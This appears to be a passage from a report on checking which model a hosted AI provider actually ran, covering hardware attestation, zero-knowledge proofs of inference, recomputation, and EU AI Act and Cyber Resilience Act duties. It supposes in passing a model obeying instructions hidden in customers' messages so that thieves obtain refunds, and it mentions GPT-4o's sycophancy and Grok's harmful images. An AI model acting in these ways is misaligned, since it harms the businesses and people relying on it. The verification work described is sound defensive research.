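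4. The shop's software checks the chip's signature and compares the measurement and the weight digest with the values it expects. It also confirms that the answer came over a connection, or with a signature, that uses the reported key.

The shop can trust the weight digest because it has checked the program that computed it, as with the policy digest in a TRACE record. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a version in which that program is public but the weights stay secret. If the report didn't cover the key, ModelCo could show a genuine report from one server and send answers from another.

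Anyone can compute the expected digest of an open-weights model. For secret weights, Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's name as a label for one digest and checking that the digest never changes. This would also expose a concealed update. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the report depends on the configuration, however well the new model imitates the old answers.

### Routing, prompts and filters outside the environment

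Suppose ModelCo measures the servers that hold its weights but not the router, the hidden prompt or the safety filter in front of them. If the shop encrypts its request to the key inside the environment, those outside parts can't read or change the request. The router can still pick a server, but the shop can see from the report which software and weights answered.

But a filter has to read a request to judge it, and a router may need to read it too. ModelCo would have to move these programs into the measured environment or decrypt requests before they reach it. If it decrypted them first, an unmeasured program could add an instruction to be generous with refunds, or drop the earlier half of a conversation. The measured server would then answer the altered request with the right weights, and every check on the report would succeed. A signed digest of the request, like the one in an ordinary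 receipt, would show that the request had changed, but not how.

An output filter causes a similar problem. If it replaced the model's answer with a refusal, the server's signature wouldn't match the new text. The shop would have an unsigned refusal and no evidence of where it came from.

If everything moved inside, the measurement would change with each new filter or bug fix, and the shop would need someone to review each version and add it to the list of accepted values. A list with several accepted values can also hide a routing fault. If Anthropic's customers had approved both the ordinary and the long-context servers in August 2025, a report from either would have passed, even for requests that reached the wrong one.

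### Attested services in use

Cai and colleagues show an attested endpoint that served Meta's Llama-3 8B. The endpoint published the measurement, links to the startup files, a digest of its connection key, and the chip's report and certificate. A user could recompute the measurement from the files and check that the key in the report was the one securing the connection. Since Llama's weights are public, a user could also compute the weight digest that the serving program should enforce.

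Apple uses a related design on its own chips. Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024, handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple publishes the server software for researchers to inspect and records the measurement of each release in a public, append-only log. A user's device encrypts its request only to servers whose attested software is in that log. Outsiders can look for code that would keep or leak personal data and check that devices accept no unlisted software. The design protects privacy and wasn't meant to show a customer that the same weights answered in March and in May. Apple also makes the chips, runs the servers and issues the certificates, so users have to trust one company for all three.

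Anthropic, which keeps its weights secret, has studied the approach with the security company Pattern Labs. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* introduces their report on servers that must prove they are trustworthy before they can read encrypted data. One aim is to protect the weights from theft. To check which weights produced an answer, a customer would also need an attestation report that covered the weights' digest.

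Protection reduces speed only slightly, at least for a small model. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3 8B on one NVIDIA H100 with and without protection. With 64 requests at once, throughput fell by 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and the wait for the first token rose by 16%, from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With one request at a time, throughput fell by 15%. Providers care most about throughput under load, because they charge by the token. These figures don't cover large models that run on many GPUs, where the traffic between chips also needs protection.

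Hardware compatibility could limit adoption more than speed. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that GPU attestation ties a provider to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic serves Claude on both, so GPU attestation alone could cover only part of its traffic.

### Physical attacks

In 2025, several groups of researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could use inexpensive equipment to defeat the protections of current AMD and Intel processors. One of these attacks, TEE.fail, extracted signing keys. AMD and Intel replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's declared threat model for the H100 also excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

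That exclusion makes sense for a company that rents a server and worries about other tenants or a dishonest administrator. It is harder to accept when the customer wants to check the provider. ModelCo has a motive to fake a report, and if it owns its data centre, it also has the physical access, time and privacy to attack the machines.

Attestation makes cheating harder even here, because the attack would still take skill and some people would know about it. The attestation would be stronger evidence if ModelCo rented its machines from a cloud company that had no stake in the deception, or if inspectors could visit. A government that ran a model would be harder to constrain. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to govern AI at the point of use and rated none of them adequate against a deployer with a state's capabilities.

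### Committing to secret weights

A *commitment* lets ModelCo fix its choice of weights in public without revealing them. In the simplest version, it picks a secret random value r and publishes

c = SHA-256(r ‖ W)

where W stands for the weights. ModelCo can't later find other weights that give the same c, so the commitment is *binding*. Nobody can learn the weights from c, so it is also *hiding*. Like the nonce in an AEX receipt, r stops anyone from testing a guess by hashing a candidate file.

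Checking the simple version would require ModelCo to reveal r and W. A proof system needs a commitment that it can use piece by piece. A common choice is a *Merkle tree*, which hashes each piece of the data, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. ModelCo can later show that a piece belongs under the root by supplying only the hashes along its path.

A commitment doesn't prove that the weights are labeled with the right model name. ModelCo could commit to its small model under the name `modelco/large` on the first day, and every later proof would be correct. The commitment does give customers a fixed reference. If an outside evaluator tests the model and gets a proof with each answer, the results apply to the committed weights, and a shop can check whether its own answers come from the same weights.

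### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. For a hosted model, the statement is roughly that the prover has weights W matching the public commitment, and that running the model with W on this request gives this answer. Unlike an attestation report, the proof doesn't require trusting a chip maker.

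Checking can be much cheaper than repeating the calculation, and matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's work, shows why. Suppose that ModelCo claims that A × B = C for three matrices with n rows and n columns. The verifier picks a random vector r and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

This check takes about 3n² multiplications, while computing A × B the ordinary way takes n³. If the arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo a large prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. Proof systems apply related checks to committed values, and the zero-knowledge ones add random masks so that the proof doesn't leak the weights.

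Producing the proof is the slow step. An early system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one inference by the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Newer systems handle far larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token.

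*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how much time and data FlashProve requires. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, once per model, and covers roughly 16 million requests. After that, one H100 with 24 processor cores proves about 110 tokens per second, so a request of 1,024 tokens takes about nine seconds. The client downloads a 6.5 MB commitment once and an 18.78 MB proof for each request, and takes 17 to 21 seconds to check a proof.

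| System | Model | Proving speed on one GPU | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 110 tokens per second | Yes |
| Attestable, alpha version | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens per second | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Roughly 40 to 65 tokens per second | No |

Attestable, a start-up, announced its system in August 2026. The figure for Sable follows from the cost per parameter and token in *Sable* (2026). Sable isn't yet zero-knowledge, so its proofs could gradually leak a closed model's weights.

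FlashProve's overhead is still large. Compared with ordinary serving of the same model on eight H100s, it needed about 72 times as much GPU time, and 94 times at the heaviest load. ModelCo couldn't afford to prove every refund decision at that rate, but it might not have to. It could sign a receipt for every answer and let the shop choose later which ones it must prove. If ModelCo had diverted 10% of requests to a smaller model, the probability that 44 random choices would include at least one of them is

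1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 99%

ModelCo would then have no valid proof for that answer. Proving one answer in a hundred would raise its GPU costs by about 72%. The outside tests described earlier struggled to detect a 10% diversion because a substitute's answers often look normal, but here a single diverted answer is enough to reveal the substitution.

FlashProve is a prototype. Anthropic used the proof assistant Lean to verify the protocol's main properties and one of its two verifiers, but it doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all agree. Neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy FlashProve, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*.

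### Proving what the production system ran

Most proof systems cover a version of the model that calculates with integers. Production systems use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round the rest. Song argues that the two versions' outputs diverge in long texts and wherever two words are almost equally likely. An honest provider that served the floating-point model might be unable to prove its own answer. A shop that demanded proofs for 44 old answers couldn't tell this failure from cheating, unless ModelCo had served the integer version all along.

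Song's FlashProve-Next leaves the production system unchanged. The provider commits to the actual weights it uses, their number format, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing words. While the model answers, the software records intermediate values. A second program then proves a random sample of the steps and accepts each one if its result is within the rounding error allowed for that operation.

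The price is a tolerance for cheating. By default, the system guarantees only to catch a provider that gets at least half of the computation wrong. If a share σ of the steps is wrong, the probability that k random samples all miss them is (1 − σ)ᵏ. Song also allows for a provider that tries up to 2⁶⁴ times to get a lucky sample. With σ = ½ and k = 105, the total risk is at most

2⁶⁴ × (½)¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹

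The system draws three such sets, for a total of 315 samples. It would need 2,073 samples, and about 6.6 times the proving work, to catch a provider that gets only a tenth of the steps wrong.

The default would catch a provider that sent a whole request to a cheaper model. It suits the refund agent less well, because changing one number in a tool call can turn a $40 refund into a $400 one. Song states that the system isn't designed to catch a provider that does the full computation and then makes small changes to the output. It also doesn't cover an outside safety classifier unless the provider commits to the classifier as a separate model.

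Slow proof generation is another obstacle. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, even in a faster mode that used 153 samples and gave weaker guarantees. Checking a proof of that size took only 10 milliseconds. Song has not yet proved that the faster mode hides the weights.

### Recomputation and rounding errors

A verifier who has the model's weights can check whether they produced an answer by running the model again, without an elaborate proof. In TOPLOC and similar methods, the provider saves a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate values as it answers. The verifier runs the request and the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the intermediate values with the fingerprint. This is faster than generating the answer because the verifier already has all the words and can process them together.

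The two runs won't match exactly. Computers round after each floating-point operation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. GPUs split long sums in different ways depending on the chip, the software and how many requests they process together.

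Such errors are tiny, but when a model scores two words almost equally, they can lead one run to pick "approve" and another "refuse", and everything after that word can differ. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that answers vary even at temperature 0 and on a user's own hardware. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts at temperature 0 to two open models hosted by several providers, and also ran the models themselves. The providers' outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers' own runs.

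Verifiers compare numbers at each step, within a tolerance, instead of comparing finished texts. The tolerance has to be wide enough to allow for legitimate differences in hardware, but if it is wide, a lightly quantised model may also pass.

At higher temperatures the verifier also needs the *seed*, the number that determines the model's random choices. Suppose the refund model gives "approve" a probability of 90% and the provider approves whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.9. If the seed produces 0.42, an honest server must answer "approve". If it produces 0.9001, rounding could lead to either answer. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues use this idea to look for stolen weights that an attacker has hidden in a model's output, since that output would contain words that the seed makes very unlikely.

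The shop can't use these methods on ModelCo because, as Song notes, the verifier needs the weights, the full request and the seed. The shop doesn't know the hidden prompt either. An auditor could run the checks for ModelCo's customers if ModelCo trusted it with all of this information.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol that takes less computation and requires the client to hold only a commitment. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values along one path through the network. The client checks them in about 12 milliseconds. But the 3.4 MB proof includes the weights on that path, so a provider with a closed model would reveal a small part of it with every check.

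### The SPICE inference chain

A verifier that accepts both hardware reports and mathematical proofs needs a common format for them. *Cryptographically Verifiable Inference Chain for AI Agent Computational Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) proposed one to SPICE, an IETF working group on digital credentials. The agent adds a log entry for each output its model produces. The entry contains the agent's identity, the model's name and digest, digests of the input and output, and either a hardware report or a zero-knowledge proof. The agent's access token carries only the Merkle root of the log, so the token stays small however long the proofs are.

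An agent can also supply both kinds of evidence, the hardware report immediately and the proof later. The draft requires more evidence for riskier uses: none about the model for reading data, a full check of the hardware report for a financial decision, and both kinds for the most critical uses. The refund agent would therefore need a hardware report for each payment.

The draft's hardware check confirms that the report covers the input and the output, and that the measurement matches the one expected for the claimed model, but it doesn't require the report to cover the digest of the weights. If the measured program could load any weights, the entry might give the right digest while the server used another model. To prevent this, the program would have to enforce the digest itself, as in the design by Cai and colleagues, or include it in the report.

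The draft, which expired on 19 September 2026, is also inconsistent about what the model's digest covers. One definition includes the inference configuration and another covers only the weights and architecture, so one program could treat a changed setting as a new model while another does not. In March 2026 Krishnan and colleagues put the limit for zero-knowledge proofs at about 100 million parameters, but FlashProve has since produced proofs for answers from a model 4,000 times that size.

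### Secret weights on the customer's machines

ModelCo could also let a large customer host the model. The customer would then control when the weights changed, but ModelCo would want to be sure that nobody could copy them. Siddique's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (Agentic AI Foundation, September 2026) describes Weight Custody Manifests, an open specification for this.

The customer receives encrypted weights and a manifest, a signed document that identifies the weights and lists the measurements of approved serving software. To start the model, the customer's server requests the decryption key from a key service. The service replies with a single-use challenge, and the server returns a hardware report that covers the challenge and a temporary public key. If the software measurement in the report is on the list, the service encrypts the decryption key to that public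 key. Someone who forwarded another machine's report therefore couldn't read the key they received. The server must renew its permission regularly, or else stop serving and erase the key.

In a demonstration, the service released a key for an approved measurement and refused one for a modified server. The test used simulated hardware reports and a placeholder key, so it shows that the rule works but not that the weights would be safe on a real machine. Siddique warns that an approved measurement only identifies the software. If the approved program has a function that exports the weights, it keeps that function inside the protected environment.

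For the shop, this arrangement would remove the main weakness of a hosted model. ModelCo couldn't quietly put new weights behind `modelco/large`, because the shop would have to install them along with a new manifest. ModelCo could still stop the agent by refusing to renew the key. The physical attacks of 2025 matter here too, but now the customer has the machines, and ModelCo has to worry that the customer will attack them.

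### Unchanged weights, new weights and acceptable behaviour

Suppose ModelCo adopts attested inference and the shop saves the weight digest from its March tests. If a report in May contains the same digest, the shop knows that the weights haven't changed. If the measurement and the other attested settings are also the same, the March results are still good evidence about the agent. If the digest is different, ModelCo has changed the weights, and the shop's software can hold back refunds until somebody has tested the new ones.

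A new digest shows that a model's weights changed, but not how much they changed or whether the new weights behave acceptably. For example, it would not have revealed that OpenAI's GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic. Similarly, a zero-knowledge proof can show which weights produced a refund decision, but not whether the decision followed the shop's policy.

Somebody has to run tests for that, and attestation can make the results more useful. *Attestable Audit* proposes that an auditing program run a benchmark on secret weights inside a protected GPU environment and issue a certificate with the score and the digest of the weights. The shop could then match that digest with the one in ModelCo's report, without the shop or the auditor's staff seeing the weights. Before switching to its next model, ModelCo could have it tested on the shop's own refund cases, including the one about the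 parcel that arrived 31 days ago. If the new model passed, the shop could approve its digest in advance, and the agent wouldn't have to stop.

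## What European Union law requires parties to record and disclose

ModelCo could refuse to publish digests or to have its next model tested in advance. Even then, a notice of each change would help the shop, because somebody could repeat the March tests before the agent paid more refunds. Two European Union laws come close to requiring model providers to tell builders that a hosted model has changed, but neither does so expressly. The AI Act (2024) regulates AI models and the systems built on them, and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA, also 2024) regulates the security of software and connected devices.

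Under the AI Act, ModelCo is the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, the builder is the "provider" of an AI system that uses that model, and the shop is a "deployer".

### Documentation for builders

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, ModelCo must make documentation available to builders and keep it up to date. It must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for builders to meet their own legal duties, but ModelCo can protect its trade secrets. Authorities can request a separate, more detailed file.

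Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, licence and training data. The list doesn't include a digest of the weights, the hidden prompts and filters, or a history of changes.

If ModelCo put a model twice the size behind `modelco/large`, it would have to correct the parameter count in its documentation, and a builder who checked would notice. But an update like OpenAI's to GPT-4o in April 2025 might leave almost every entry in Annex XII unchanged. A builder could argue that sycophancy is a limitation that the documentation must describe, but OpenAI didn't know about the sycophancy when it released the update.

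The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories fill in a standard form that lists the public versions of the model it covers. They revise the form when its contents change, including for updated versions of the model, and keep old editions for ten years. They also promise to answer builders' requests for other necessary information, normally within 14 days. A builder could ask whether the weights changed in April, although the provider might reply that the answer is confidential. The Code doesn't commit signatories to tell builders who haven't asked about changes.

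The form has an entry for any available evidence of the model's authenticity. Its examples are a secure hash, if the provider distributes the model's files, and the endpoint's address, if the provider offers the model as a service. An endpoint's address can stay the same when the model behind it changes.

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, later development by the same provider belongs to the life cycle of the same model, so a provider making a routine update revises its existing documentation instead of writing a new set. The Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ansari points out that this threshold doesn't count computation used for inference, when the model answers requests. Providers of such models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission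 that supervises them, but the Act doesn't require them to send the reports to builders.

Unstable model names can also hamper regulators. In late December 2025, news reports revealed that xAI's model Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and the Commission opened proceedings under another law, the Digital Services Act. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed as a fix.

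### Duties for high-risk agents

The AI Act's strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education, so the refund agent probably isn't high-risk. But if the same builder also sold employers an agent that ranks job applicants with the same model, `modelco/large`, Annex III would cover that agent.

The builder must prepare technical documentation before selling the applicant-ranking agent and keep it up to date. The documentation must describe any pre-trained systems from third parties and how the builder used them, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Small companies can use a simplified form. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), amended the Act to extend this option to somewhat larger companies.

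The agent must also record events automatically throughout its life. Under Article 12, the logs must help identify situations that could lead to a substantial modification, which would require the builder to assess the agent again. This is a good reason to log the model name in each response. Builders and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The builder must also monitor the agent's performance after sale, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

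The amended Article 25(4) gives the builder its best chance of getting notice. It requires a written agreement between the builder of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a component. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the builder needs to comply fully with the Act. The original text covered suppliers of AI systems, tools, services, components and processes, and the amendment added suppliers of AI models. The amendment also made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

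Article 25(4) doesn't mention notice of changes. The builder can argue that notice is necessary because, without it, the builder can't keep its documentation accurate or know when to repeat its tests. ModelCo might answer that its public documentation is enough. If the builder buys access through a reseller, the reseller may be the supplier that has to sign, and it can pass on only what ModelCo tells it.

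### When the model changes without the builder's knowledge

Before selling a high-risk system, the builder must check it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Under the Act, a change made after the system goes on the market is a *substantial modification* if the builder didn't foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

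Suppose ModelCo replaces the weights in 2028 without telling the builder, and the applicant-ranking agent's accuracy falls below the level stated in its instructions. The legal text allows two readings of this case.

On a literal reading, this is a substantial modification. The definition doesn't require the builder to make the change or to know about it. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may require a new assessment, and operating systems often come from another company. The agent would then need a new assessment from the day of the switch, even if the builder learned of it months later.

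On a narrower reading, only changes by the builder or by someone who takes over the system count. Annex IV, which sets out the technical documentation, requires a description of relevant changes "made by the provider", meaning here the builder. Article 25 also supports this reading, because a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system replaces the original builder as its legal provider. The legislators probably didn't intend ModelCo's update to count, because ModelCo could then become responsible for an applicant-ranking agent it had never heard of, along with every other high-risk agent whose compliance the update affected.

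The literal reading fits the definition better, but its consequences under Article 25 are hard to accept. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, and these would be the natural place to settle the question. Even under the narrower reading, the builder must keep the agent accurate throughout its life and must correct or withdraw it if the builder finds that it no longer complies. The readings differ mainly on whether the builder must also repeat the formal assessment.

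A builder could reduce the uncertainty by stating in the initial assessment that ModelCo may replace the model, and by listing tests that any replacement must pass before the agent uses it. An authority might then treat a replacement that passed those tests as a foreseen change. A bare statement that "the model may change" would be harder to defend, since it would cover any change. The Act expressly exempts planned changes only for systems that continue to learn after sale, and it is unclear whether that includes a model whose provider swaps the weights.

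The same problem affects older agents. If the builder first sells the applicant-ranking agent before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. According to recital 39 of the amendment, further copies can stay on sale without new obligations as long as the design "remains unchanged". The recital doesn't cover changes a supplier makes to a hosted component. On a strict reading, the builder could lose the exemption because of an update it didn't know about.

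### Is the hosted model part of the product?

The CRA applies to "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware together with any *remote data processing* that belongs to them. The Commission published non-binding guidance on the CRA on 27 July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, software is in scope only if users download, install or otherwise receive it. The CRA therefore covers the refund agent if the shop installs the archive. If the builder runs the agent on its own server and the shop only uses it through a website, the CRA usually won't apply.

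Remote data processing counts as part of the product if it meets three conditions:

1. It takes place at a distance from the product.
2. Without it, the product couldn't perform one of its functions.
3. The manufacturer designed and developed the software, or somebody else did so under the manufacturer's responsibility.

ModelCo's model meets the first two conditions because the refund agent can't decide anything without it. It fails the third because ModelCo developed the model for all its customers and the builder only buys access, so the model is outside the product. The consultancy Thomas Murray notes that the guidance distinguishes remote processing within a product from outside dependencies and third-party components that require due diligence.

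The result would be different for an agent like Claude Code, which users install and which calls models from its maker, Anthropic. The software that serves the model would probably count as part of the product, so Anthropic would have to include it in the product's risk assessment. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that the guidance leaves such services exposed to overlapping duties under the CRA and NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important services. A model that ModelCo built solely for the refund agent's builder, to the builder's specifications, might also meet the third condition.

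The Commission has given a clearer answer on the CRA's own rule on substantial modification. In its view, a major change to a third party's cloud service doesn't substantially modify the product, because the manufacturer isn't responsible for that service. The Commission encourages manufacturers to get such suppliers to tell them about changes, which leaves the builder to negotiate for notice. The same switch of weights could therefore require a new assessment under the literal reading of the AI Act but not under the CRA.

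### Components, due diligence and incident reports

The CRA requires the builder to draw up a machine-readable software bill of materials that covers at least the product's top-level dependencies. For the refund agent, these would include libraries in the container image. The CRA defines the bill as a record of components *included* in the product's software, so the builder can apparently leave out the hosted model, although the AI inventory formats have a place for it. The technical documentation should still describe the outside service the agent relies on. Authorities can ask for the bill, but the builder doesn't have to show it to the shop.

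Article 13(5) of the CRA requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence on third-party components so that they don't compromise the product's security. For a hosted model, the builder could read ModelCo's security documents, test the API and ask for notice of changes in the contract. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, but the CRA doesn't require the component's maker to announce ordinary changes.

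According to Orrick, manufacturers must keep their risk assessments and technical documentation current whether or not an update counts as a substantial modification. They must also test their products regularly and revise the tests as new threats appear. These duties last at least five years, unless the product is likely to be in use for less time. Providers can retire models at much shorter notice, so a builder may have to support one agent through several models.

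Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to national response teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Switching models isn't reportable in itself. But if the new model obeyed instructions hidden in customers' messages and thieves used this to obtain refunds, the builder might have to report it.

Once the manufacturer becomes aware that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a more detailed notification. Its final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix becomes available. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) notes that ENISA's reporting platform doesn't yet record when the manufacturer became aware. The manufacturer therefore has to prove that time from its own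 records, and a signed log with an independent timestamp would be good evidence.

### Records, dates and cryptographic proof

The amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, mainly because the technical standards were late. The CRA's dates, listed in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, haven't changed. As of December 2026, the main records and their dates are:

| Record | Who must keep or send it | Who can see it | Applies from |
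|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation of a general-purpose model | ModelCo | Builders; authorities can get a fuller version | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Technical documentation and logs of a high-risk system | Builder; deployers also keep logs | Authorities | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Agreement on information and access for a high-risk system | Builder and its supplier | The parties | The same dates |
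| Reports of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Builder | ENISA and national response teams | 11 September 2026 |
| Software bill of materials and CRA technical documentation | Builder | Authorities | 11 December 2027 |

Neither law requires cryptographic proof of which model answered a request. Under the AI Act, a responsible person must sign the test reports in the technical documentation, but the Act doesn't specify a digital signature. Signatories of the Code of Practice promise to protect their documentation from unintended alteration, but the Code doesn't prescribe a method.

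The CRA comes closer to requiring cryptography for the agent's own files. Products must protect their programs and settings against unauthorised changes, and manufacturers must distribute updates securely. Signing the refund agent's archive would help meet both requirements.

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect that AI produced it. A recital lists watermarks, metadata and cryptographic proof of a file's origin among the possible techniques. A mark can meet this requirement without identifying the model or its version. For example, it can show only that AI wrote an email to a customer. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply.

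For high-risk agents, Article 25(4) could eventually lead to stronger evidence. It bases the help a supplier must give on the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which changes as technology does. Today, a builder who demanded a hardware report with every answer would have a weak case, because the leading model providers don't routinely offer one. If several began to, the builder could argue that ModelCo had to offer one too.
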